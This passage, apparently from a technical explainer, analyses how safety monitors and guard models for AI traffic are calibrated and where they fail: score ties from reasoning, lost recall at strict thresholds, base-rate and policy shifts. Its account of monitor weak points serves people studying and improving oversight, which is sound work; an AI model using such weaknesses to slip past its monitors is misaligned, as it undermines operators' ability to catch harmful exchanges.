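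| Exchange Y | 2, 1, 1 | 58% | 45% |

Y ranks above X before scaling and below it afterwards. This happens because halving the logits brings the three probabilities closer together, and Y has substantial probability on two labels other than "unsafe", while X has it on only one. A developer can avoid this by combining the three labels into one harm score before recalibrating.

Fitting a separate curve for each language or type of request can also change how exchanges from different groups rank against each other. This may improve the ranking, since a score of 30% might mean something different in each group.

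### Recalibration that merges scores

Binning replaces all the scores in a range with the harm rate observed there. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier that assigns a 70% chance of malignancy to every case it calls malignant and a 20% chance to every case it calls benign. If those match the observed rates, the classifier is well calibrated, but the doctor can't use its scores to tell the clear cases from the doubtful ones.

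The cost is easy to calculate for a monitor. Suppose monitor E scores 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and is perfectly calibrated.

| Score before binning | Exchanges | Harmful | Score after binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 75% |
| 0.25% | 9,900 | 25 | 0.25% |

The calibration error is zero before and after binning. Before binning, an operator could catch 45 harmful exchanges with 5 false alarms. Afterwards, the top 100 exchanges all have the same score, so catching 45 harmful ones means flagging 60 of the 100 at random, with 15 false alarms. An account ban requires a score above 83%, which 50 exchanges had before binning and none have now. Yet the resolution under the Brier score falls by only about 4%, because it averages over all thresholds and so barely reflects the loss among the highest scores.

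Isotonic regression merges scores more selectively, only where the observed harm rate falls as the score rises. For example, if a monitor scores three groups of ten exchanges at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the groups contain 5, 4 and 9 harmful exchanges, the harm rate drops from 50% to 40% between the first two groups. Isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives all twenty exchanges 45%. The top group gets 90%.

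On these 30 exchanges, the operator loses nothing from the merger. A threshold at 70% would have caught 13 of the 18 harmful exchanges with 7 false alarms. Flagging the top group plus a random 55% of the merged group gives the same expected number of false alarms and catches about 14 harmful exchanges. In general, isotonic regression removes only thresholds that do no better than a random mixture of two others. Berta and colleagues describe this as preserving the convex hull of the ROC curve, which plots recall against false positive rate.

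But the guarantee holds only for the data used for fitting. If the 70% group had few harmful exchanges only by chance, the merger erases a real distinction. This is a particular danger when harm is rare. Every merged group contains at least one harmful exchange, except a single group at the bottom with a score of zero. A calibration sample with ten harmful exchanges therefore leaves at most eleven different scores, no matter how many harmless ones it contains. An operator aiming for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 may find no threshold that gives a rate close to that.

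A simple remedy is to keep both scores. The operator can use the recalibrated score as the probability and the original score to rank exchanges with the same recalibrated score.

### Training methods that change the ranking

The methods so far adjust a finished monitor. Others try to make a network calibrated while it learns, and these can change which cases rank above which. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, tested four of them on image classifiers:

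- Label smoothing replaces the training target of 100% for the right class with something lower, such as 90%, and divides the rest among the other classes.
- Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probability over several classes.
- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with correspondingly blended labels.
- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. In a common version, an image with 90% on the right class counts for a hundredth of its usual loss.

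The researchers compared each method with ordinary training on log loss, using three network designs and five image datasets, and repeated most runs three times. Their AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it measures whether confidence helps to find mistakes. The table gives results for the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and for the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

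| Training method | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: AUROC | ImageNet: ECE | ImageNet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 0.048 | 0.909 | 0.034 | 0.868 |
| Label smoothing | 0.039 | 0.760 | 0.059 | 0.851 |
| Entropy regularisation | 0.043 | 0.883 | 0.020 | 0.864 |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.844 | 0.018 | 0.865 |
| Focal loss | 0.035 | 0.845 | 0.082 | 0.852 |

On CIFAR-10, every method lowered both the calibration error and the AUROC. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC most but slightly raised accuracy, from 93.7% to 94.1%, so a developer watching only accuracy and calibration error would have seen only improvements. The AUROC fell much less elsewhere. On ImageNet it fell by less than two percentage points, and with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 neither mixup nor focal loss lowered it. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting explains the difference. The ordinary networks classified 99.99% of their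 CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only about 78% of their ImageNet ones.

In some of these results, the network got worse in both respects, so there was no trade-off. For example, label smoothing raised ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.027 to 0.038 and cut its AUROC from 0.938 to 0.735.

Singh and colleagues explain the losses with a formula. If a network is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps in the ECE have the same sign, and

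$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

A method can therefore reduce the ECE by making the network less confident in all its answers, right or wrong. That doesn't explain the fall in AUROC. If the same increasing function lowered every confidence, the ranking would stay the same, as it does when Platt scaling adjusts a harm score. Training must therefore have reordered the images. A plausible reason is that label smoothing sets the same target for every image, which lowers confidence on the easiest ones and makes them harder to distinguish from the doubtful ones.

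The paper also argues that a higher AUROC lowers the ECE, but its derivation seems to confuse two kinds of accuracy. The accuracy in the formula is the share of images the network classifies correctly. The paper replaces it with the accuracy of sorting right answers from wrong ones by their confidence, averaged over thresholds.

A fairer test would compare these methods with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues later trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, this way on CIFAR-10 and got an ECE of about 0.007. The lowest ECE Singh and colleagues report on that dataset is 0.017. The networks and training recipes differ, but the comparison suggests that calibrated confidence on these images does not require worse ranking.

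Label smoothing has a further problem when harm is rare. Suppose a developer trains a monitor with targets of 95% for harmful exchanges and 5% for harmless ones. For a group in which 1% of exchanges are harmful, the score that minimises the training loss is

$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 5.9\%$$

so even perfect training gives a score almost six times too high. In other words, label smoothing makes the loss improper, and Berta and colleagues switched it off in one of their networks for this reason.

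### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

Training has another effect on the two errors, even with an ordinary loss. Developers usually train a network for many epochs, or passes through the training data, and keep the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. That loss includes calibration error, which the developer could remove later at almost no cost. Berta and colleagues propose ignoring it until the end:

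1. Train for one epoch.
2. Fit a temperature on the validation set.
3. Record the validation loss after scaling, which estimates the refinement error.
4. Repeat, and keep the network from the epoch with the lowest recorded loss.
5. Recalibrate that network.

Suppose a monitor's validation loss is 0.075 bits after 20 epochs and 0.090 bits after 40. Recalibrating the monitor by scaling lowers these losses to 0.070 and 0.060. The usual rule is to keep the epoch with the lowest loss before scaling, which is epoch 20. The new rule is to compare losses after scaling, which favors epoch 40 and gives a final loss of 0.060 instead of 0.070.

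The two errors can reach their lowest points at different times because a network that already separates the training examples almost perfectly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. It then becomes overconfident on new data, though its ranking of that data may still be improving.

Berta and colleagues analyse this for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The direction of the weight vector determines the ranking, and its length determines how far the scores lie from 50%. They prove that temperature scaling is optimal in an idealised bell-curve case. In that case, the model is calibrated when the length, suitably measured, matches how well the direction separates the classes, but training doesn't guarantee this match. The analysis uses a penalty on large weights to represent early stopping, and the best penalty for ranking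 is generally not the best one for calibration.

Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. Calibration error nearly always does when most inputs are about equally informative, which resembles what happens with images. If a few informative inputs are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Choosing by refinement error is calculated to reduce log loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% in the most favourable settings.

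The gains in the image experiments were small. The next table shows log loss on test images, averaged over ten runs, with temperature scaling at the end in both cases.

| Network and dataset | Epoch chosen by ordinary loss | Epoch chosen by loss after scaling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 3% |
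| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 3% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 0.120 | 0.119 | 1% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, so the network separated the classes better. On CIFAR-100, the same network's accuracy and Brier score hardly changed, while its ECE after scaling fell from 0.019 to 0.016. At least part of that gain seems to come from reducing calibration error that a single temperature couldn't remove. Choosing the epoch by validation accuracy, which is simpler still, did almost as well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100.

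Berta and colleagues also tried the method on 196 tabular datasets (rows of numbers and categories), using one decision-tree model and two neural networks. It helped on most of the datasets with at least 10,000 rows, and often improved accuracy and AUROC too. Results on smaller datasets were noisy. A dataset of 10,000 rows has a validation set of 1,600, which would be plenty if the classes were balanced. But if 1% of those rows were harmful exchanges, a developer would be choosing between epochs based on 16 harmful examples.

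### RefCal, and whether there is a trade-off at all

RefCal, the method that Hebbalaguppe and colleagues propose, also deals with separation first. It uses a different loss to train the network to separate the classes, rather than just choosing a better moment to stop training.

In the first stage, the network trains for 1,000 epochs to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same class are close together and images of different classes are far apart. In the second stage, the researchers freeze that part of the network and train a simple classifier on top for another 100 epochs, using one of the usual calibration losses.

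They compared networks trained with each calibration loss alone and with RefCal added. The table shows selected results, including some of the worst. Each cell gives the value without RefCal and then with it. AUC measures how well the network separates the classes. Datasets marked LT are versions of CIFAR in which some classes have far fewer training images than others.

| Loss and dataset | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
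|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, CIFAR-100-LT | 48% → 58% | 0.940 → 0.962 | 0.217 → 0.138 |
| MMCE, CIFAR-100-LT | 49% → 56% | 0.944 → 0.950 | 0.259 → 0.079 |
| Label smoothing, CIFAR-100-LT | 48% → 59% | 0.921 → 0.967 | 0.092 → 0.088 |
| Mixup, CIFAR-100 | 78% → 75% | 0.985 → 0.982 | 0.055 → 0.270 |
| Focal loss with MDCA, TinyImageNet | 65% → 64% | 0.985 → 0.986 | 0.032 → 0.100 |
| LogitNorm, CIFAR-10-LT | 87% → 89% | 0.990 → 0.985 | 0.031 → 0.742 |

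(MMCE and MDCA are training penalties for miscalibration, and LogitNorm holds the overall size of the logits constant during training.)

RefCal improved all three measures in most of the CIFAR-100-LT comparisons, often by a lot. But adding it to mixup made all three worse on CIFAR-100, and adding it to LogitNorm made calibration much worse on CIFAR-10-LT. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues acknowledge that RefCal combines poorly with some losses, including mixup, and leave explaining why to future work.

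The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing. On CIFAR-100-LT, the ordinary network has an ECE of 0.217 and the temperature-scaled one has 0.283, although a well-fitted temperature should normally reduce the calibration error of an overconfident network. The temperature-scaled network's accuracy is also two points lower. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the two rows can't describe the same network. RefCal's ECE of 0.076 with temperature scaling therefore looks better than it would against a properly scaled baseline.

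Hebbalaguppe and colleagues say that calibration and refinement conflict only if the total error is constant. They don't derive this, but it follows from splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error. If the two have a fixed sum, one can fall only when the other rises. Monitor B is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0097, all of it refinement error. Suppose monitor C gave its upper band a score of 2% instead of the correct 80%. Its refinement error would still be 0.0036, but it would gain a calibration error of 0.0061, so its total would also be 0.0097. Someone comparing these two monitors might conclude that good separation requires worse calibration. But the operator of the distorted C could restore the 80% score and lower the total to 0.0036 without losing any separation.

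This argument shows that calibration and sharpness don't have to conflict, but not that every method avoids a conflict. In one exception from RefCal's own results, on CIFAR-100-LT, the version with MMCE had a much lower ECE than the version with log loss alone (0.079 against 0.138), but also a lower AUC (0.950 against 0.962) and lower accuracy. Both versions learned to separate the classes the same way in the first stage, so the calibration loss in the second stage is probably the cause. With label smoothing, the second stage improved both measures.

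### What carries over to safety monitors

The results about adjusting finished scores are mathematical, so they hold for guard models and probes as well as for image classifiers. The experimental results on training come almost entirely from images and tabular data. One exception is a 2024 study by Ranjan and colleagues, cited by Berta and colleagues, which found that choosing the training epoch by the loss measured after adjustments such as temperature scaling also helped when training language models to follow instructions.

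Monitors may show similar effects, for two reasons. Developers often make guard models by fine-tuning a language model on a limited set of labelled examples, and Berta and colleagues point out that making several passes over such data brings back the risk of overfitting. Many probes are also logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, which is the model the researchers analyse. A probe's developer could choose the penalty that gives the lowest validation loss after recalibration, which takes very little computation.

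The size of the effects is much harder to carry over, because the image studies don't have the imbalance that monitors face. Even CIFAR-100-LT, whose training data is uneven, has 100 test images of every class. The AUROC that Singh and colleagues use would also be a poor guide to a monitor. It measures how often confidence is higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one. With a threshold of 50%, it is 0.70 for B, which never flags anything, and only 0.75 for C, because half of C's wrong verdicts are harmful exchanges that it passes with 99.8% confidence, the same confidence as in nearly all of its right verdicts. The ordinary AUROC, which compares harmful exchanges with harmless ones, is 0.70 for B and 0.90 for C. A calibration method could therefore change a monitor's ability to find harm without much effect on the AUROC used in the image studies.

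## Do more confident monitors separate harmful from harmless better?

When a language model serving as a monitor writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, its scores usually end up closer to 0 and 1. A perfect monitor would give only those two scores, but a monitor's scores can also become more extreme without separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones any better. The monitor may then lose most of its recall if its operator can tolerate few false alarms.

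### What reasoning did to a safety classifier

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran language models as classifiers with and without written reasoning. One task was to judge whether a user's prompt or a model's answer was safe. The other was to spot hallucinations, here meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support. The researchers used five general models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three models built to reason at length, and a few fine-tuned for one of the tasks. For safety, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 127,000 labelled examples with written reasoning. They tested the safety classifiers on nine datasets and the hallucination detectors on six.

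The researchers calculated the score the same way in both conditions, from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the model's next word. Without reasoning, they ended the prompt with the opening of a verdict, so that the next word had to be the label. With reasoning, they added the same opening after the model had written its reasoning.

These are the averages for the fine-tuned safety classifier:

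| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 50% threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning made the classifier more accurate, but it raised many false alarms. At the 50% threshold, it caught 76.9% of the harmful items and flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones. In a set of 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, that would mean about 77 correct flags and 1,500 false alarms. If the operator could tolerate only 99 false alarms, the classifier would catch 14 harmful exchanges with reasoning and 40 without.

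Average recall at a 1% false positive rate fell for all nine models tested on safety and all ten tested on hallucinations, but the size of the drop varied a lot. On safety, recall fell from 32.6% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 31.7% to 8.1% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Accuracy rose slightly less consistently, in seven of the nine models tested on safety and nine of the ten tested on hallucinations.

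Chegini and colleagues describe reasoning as generally improving AUROC, a measure of overall ranking, and hurting only at strict thresholds. That fits most of their hallucination results. At a 1% false positive rate, the hallucination detector Lynx-8B caught 35% of hallucinations with reasoning and 46% without it. At 15%, it caught 78% with reasoning and 72% without, so whether to use reasoning depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. The description fits the safety results less well, because reasoning lowered AUROC for seven of the nine models.

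### How false alarms end up among the top scores

With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 10% or above 90%. Without it, many more were between 30% and 70%.

A strict threshold can fail when many items share a monitor's highest score. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, and the monitor gives its highest score, 99.9%, to 770 of the harmful items and 150 of the harmless ones. A threshold at 99.9% flags all 920, for a false positive rate of 15%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The operator could reach a 1% false positive rate by flagging a random fifteenth of the 920, but would then catch only about 51 harmful items, or 5%.

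The real classifier's average of 13.8% is better than that, so the ranking among its top scores was still somewhat useful, though on two of the datasets it was almost useless. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, the classifier with reasoning caught 97% of the harmful items at the 50% threshold and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. When the threshold was raised to limit false alarms to 5%, recall fell to 2.6%. Picking at random from the flagged items would have caught about 27% at the same false alarm rate, so some harmless items must have scored at least as high as nearly all the harmful ones. The AUROC on this dataset was still 0.894. Without reasoning, the classifier caught 78% of the harmful items with 1% false alarms.

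Extreme scores alone don't cause this, since Platt scaling can also push scores towards 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. Reasoning must therefore have reordered the cases or produced ties.

Some ties come only from rounding. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) examined two models that reveal their token probabilities and found that 65% to 94% of the scores were above 0.99, where many become identical when rounded to four decimals. Applying temperature scaling before rounding spread the scores out. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of cases it could decide within a 5% error limit from 0–5% to 63–75%. With unrounded scores, temperature scaling would have made no difference. Operators can avoid such ties more simply by storing the log-odds, but that can't help when a harmless exchange gets a higher score than a harmful one.

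Newer guard models show the same crowding. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter guard model that reasons about text and images gave 99.8% of cases a score of 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. Na ran the models in a 16-bit number format that has no values between 0.996 and 1, so rounding may have caused some of the ties. Na's own guard model, which scores without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. The two guards have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

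### Does reasoning inflate confidence?

Chegini and colleagues also measured how the score changes while the model reasons. They stopped the reasoning after each token (a word or part of a word), added the opening of the verdict and read the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" started at 9% and ended at 99%. When they averaged the scores over cases that ended as false alarms, the average rose steadily towards certainty in every setting they plotted.

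The researchers conclude that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors. The rising averages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers selected cases that ended with high scores. Even a calibrated monitor's scores would tend to rise in such cases and fall in the ones it passed. However, a calibrated monitor would rarely be almost certain that a harmless exchange was harmful, and this happened often. Comparing all the scores with and without reasoning gives better evidence, because it includes the cases that ended well.

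Some experiments suggest that the reasoning contributes little to the verdict. When Na had the guard for text and images write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. In a separate experiment in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model on the same data with and without written reasoning. Its average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. The accuracy gain in the Apple study therefore looks less general. One possible explanation is that Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned model had learned from examples with reasoning, so turning the reasoning off could have made it somewhat less accurate.

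Reasoning has a similar effect on models that grade text. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate or compare answers and measured the probability of each possible rating. When GPT-4o scored single answers, writing a short explanation first cut the spread of these probabilities by more than half. When the average rating was used instead of the most likely one, the models agreed with human preferences better without the explanation in 30 of the 40 cases in which they scored answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model loses its initial uncertainty when it commits to one line of reasoning.

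Using only the most likely rating also discards information. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely rating in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the average rating agreed with the human preference 72% of the time.

### Asking the monitor how sure it is

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so an operator may have to ask the model for its confidence. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods by having QwQ-32B give a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows average recall on the safety datasets at a 1% false positive rate. (The token scores differ from the earlier results for QwQ-32B because the prompt was different.)

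| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence caught no harmful items at this false positive rate on five of the nine datasets. On XSTest it caught 0% of them, while the token probability caught 95%. The two scores still ranked cases similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

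Chegini and colleagues suspect that the model outputs too few different numbers, and other work supports this. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidence took at most 12 different values on any dataset, and the five most common values covered 92% of the answers. If the highest value covers 5% of the harmless cases, the only way to keep false alarms to 1% is to flag nothing. In the same study, using the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written, instead of only the number it wrote, gave at least 630 different values and slightly improved the ranking. This only works for operators with access to token probabilities.

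A yes-or-no verdict is even coarser. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled verdict as a one-bit version of the token probability that loses most of the information about ranking.

Token probabilities aren't always better than stated confidence. With reasoning, stated confidence had higher recall on three of the nine datasets, including OpenAI's moderation set, where it caught 29% against 7% for token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews research on ordinary questions, where some studies favour each method, and finds that which one does better can depend on how they are measured, even for the same answers.

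### Averaging the two scores

Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the scores with and without reasoning keeps much of what each mode does well. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B caught 27% of hallucinations without reasoning and 71% with it, both at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging the two scores caught 79%.

A likely reason is that the direct score breaks ties. Suppose two exchanges both score 99.9% after reasoning, but 80% and 40% without it. Their averages are about 90% and 70%, so a threshold can separate them. This helps only if the direct score tends to be higher for harmful exchanges.

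On the safety datasets, averaging mainly avoided the damage done by reasoning. For the five general models, the average's recall at a 1% false positive rate was between 3 points lower and 1 point higher than recall without reasoning, so an operator who cares only about strict thresholds would gain little from running the reasoning as well. The average's accuracy was close to or slightly above that of the more accurate mode. An operator who uses the average should recalibrate it, because averaging can spoil calibration.

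The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. When QwQ-32B used reasoning, this instruction raised its recall on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false positive rate, so it must have changed how the model ranked the prompts. Even so, the models generally did better without reasoning.

### Confidence in older guard models

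Guard models gave extreme scores even before many of them used reasoning. In a 2024 study, Liu and colleagues plotted the confidence of four guard models on one set of prompts. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The fourth, a version of Aegis Guard, was less extreme and had the lowest calibration error on that set, 12.6% against 19.7% to 28.6% for the other three.

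On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. A high ECE doesn't prove overconfidence, because ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. If both figures describe the same verdicts, most of WildGuard's calibration error came from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than that share, because confidence can't exceed 100%. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

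Liu and colleagues tried several ways to correct the scores afterwards. One of them, contextual calibration, measures which label the guard model favours on a blank input and corrects its other scores for that bias. It reduced Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. With two labels, the correction adds the same constant to every prompt's log-odds, so the ranking of prompts doesn't change.

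### Scoring the text instead of the label

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model from *Safety Reconstructed*, calculates its score by measuring how well each label explains the text, whereas most guard models read the text and predict the label.

It is built on a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To score a prompt, the system works as follows:

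1. Label the prompt "unsafe" and hide a random 15% of its tokens.
2. Record how much probability the model gives to the hidden tokens, using the label and the visible tokens as clues.
3. Repeat with other random selections, three in all, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the label "safe".

The averages estimate the log-probability of the whole text under each label, and the score is the difference between them:

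$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

To judge an answer, the system hides only words in the answer and leaves the user's prompt visible.

The score $s$ estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which an operator combines with the base rate using Bayes' rule. A score of 3 corresponds to a ratio of about 20. LLaDA-Guard converts this into a 95% chance of harm by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If 1% of texts were harmful, the same ratio would give only a 17% chance. An operator should therefore adjust the published probabilities to the base rate of ordinary traffic, even if they were well calibrated on the test data.

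This method makes it harder for the model to rely on one suspicious phrase, because every word contributes to the score. When the researchers revealed prompts a tenth at a time, Qwen3Guard's and WildGuard's scores often jumped from low to nearly certain at a phrase such as "credit card details". LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. However, the method needs six passes through the model with the default settings, while an ordinary guard model typically needs one.

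The researchers compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guard models. The next table shows four of the thirteen. AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. Like AUROC, it depends on the ranking of the scores rather than their size, but it also depends on how common harmful examples are in the test set.

| | ECE | AUPRC | F1 at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 92.7% | 84.9% |
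| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 87.3% | 78.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 92.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 94.1% | 82.8% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE of all thirteen monitors, at 0.0875. Qwen3Guard had the best ranking but one of the higher ECEs, while Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest ECE but ranked cases worst of these four. A buyer who chose by ECE alone would prefer Llama Guard 3 to Qwen3Guard and get a monitor that is worse at separating harmful from harmless cases.

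Some of LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in calibration comes from the choice of datasets. The average ECE includes a dataset of only harmless prompts, which the AUPRC and F1 averages leave out. Without it, the gap in ECE would be about half as large, with LLaDA-Guard at 0.077 and WildGuard at 0.088. LLaDA-Guard would still have the lowest ECE of all thirteen monitors.

Poor calibration can lower a monitor's F1 at a default threshold, as results on ToxicChat show. Qwen3Guard had a higher AUPRC there than LLaDA-Guard, 89.8% against 84.5%, but a lower F1, 68.9% against 77.6%. A better threshold, or recalibration on labelled examples, could raise Qwen3Guard's F1 without retraining.

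It isn't clear how much of LLaDA-Guard's calibration comes from the scoring method. When the researchers had the same trained model predict the label directly, its average AUPRC on five datasets fell from 91.6% to 88.9%. This suggests scoring the text improves separation, though the comparison favours that method because they had trained the model for it. They didn't report the direct version's ECE, so the better calibration could also come from the base model or the training data.

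### Calibration, sharpness or resolution?

The measurements in these studies answer different questions, and only some of them concern a monitor's ability to find harm.

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 and 1 | Sharpness |
| Reasoning raised accuracy | Separation at a 50% threshold, which also depends on calibration |
| Reasoning cut recall at a 1% false positive rate | Separation among the highest scores |
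| Several older guard models were mostly over 90% confident | Sharpness |
| WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on jailbreaks | Calibration |
| LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE | Calibration |
| Qwen3Guard had the highest AUPRC | Separation, averaged over many thresholds |

None of the studies reports resolution itself. Chegini and colleagues could estimate it by recalibrating their scores, which would show whether the better verdicts near 50% make up for the worse ranking among the highest scores. But an operator who can accept a false positive rate of only 1% would still need to know the recall at that rate. The LLaDA-Guard comparison doesn't report recall at a low false positive rate, so it doesn't show which of its guard models would catch the most harm for such an operator.

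## What happens at a fixed threshold when the inputs change?

A monitor's recall at a 1% false positive rate describes it only on the kind of inputs the developer tested. Operators often set a threshold once and keep it for months, while users bring new tasks, attackers bring new attacks and the company revises its rules. Statisticians call a difference between the data behind a threshold and the data in use a distribution shift. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, describes the standard types. For a monitor they amount to three changes:

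- The base rate changes, but harmful exchanges still look as they did before, and so do harmless ones (prior probability shift, or label shift).
- The kind of input changes, for example from short questions to long documents, but the same input still counts as harmful or harmless (covariate shift).
- The definition of harm changes, so the operator now forbids something it used to allow, or the reverse (concept shift).

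These often happen together. When a new jailbreak spreads, harmful requests become more common and also look different.

### When only the base rate changes

If harmful and harmless exchanges look the same as before, every score keeps its likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the operator only has to swap the old prior odds for the new ones. With $\pi$ for the old base rate and $\pi'$ for the new one, the corrected score $s'$ is given by

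$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose a monitor is calibrated on data in which 20% of exchanges are harmful, and it assigns one exchange an 80% chance of harm. That raises the odds of harm from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 16. In traffic where 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the same ratio gives odds of 16 to 999, or a 1.6% chance of harm. If half the calibration data had been harmful, as in many benchmarks, a score of 80% would correspond to a 0.4% chance of harm in this traffic.

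The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so a fixed threshold keeps its recall and its false positive rate. An operator who only wants to limit false alarms to 1% of harmless exchanges can leave the scores and the threshold as they are, although precision will fall. An operator who acts above a 9.1% chance of harm must either correct the scores and keep the threshold at 9.1%, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 96%.

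The correction works only if the scores were calibrated to begin with. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds. If the 80% should have been 67%, the odds were double what they should have been, and the corrected 1.6% is also about double the right value.

The operator also needs to know the new base rate. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) favour an older method that estimates this rate from unlabelled cases. The method starts with a guess at the rate, uses it to correct the scores, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. It too needs calibrated scores, so they recalibrate the network first. The method is fragile for a monitor because harm is rare.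 If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, scoring the harmless ones 0.1 percentage points too high can add as much to the average as all the harmful ones do. Having people read a random sample is safer, but the sample has to be large.

### When the rules change

A new rule can turn a monitor's correct verdicts into mistakes even if users behave as they did before. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers usually train and test a guard model under one fixed definition of harm. That definition can change between versions. The first Llama Guard used a list of six categories, and the third used a different list of 13. Recalibrating a monitor on old labels doesn't help, because it only makes the scores match the old definition better.

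Some guard models read the policy as part of their input, so an operator can in principle change the rules by editing the text. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking examples that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, switched in only 36%, even though it had the best F1 of the three setups with the full policy. It had apparently learned a fixed idea of harm as well as how to read policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) likewise found that, for images, recognising unsafe content and responding to a changed policy are different abilities.

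If the policy is missing from the input, no threshold can make up for it. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) built 64 pairs of exchanges. The two exchanges in each pair had identical text, but an outside rule permitted one and forbade the other. A classifier given only the text was right in 64 of the 128 cases, because it had to classify both exchanges in a pair the same way. A classifier that also used the rule was right in all 128.

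### A frozen threshold on new kinds of input

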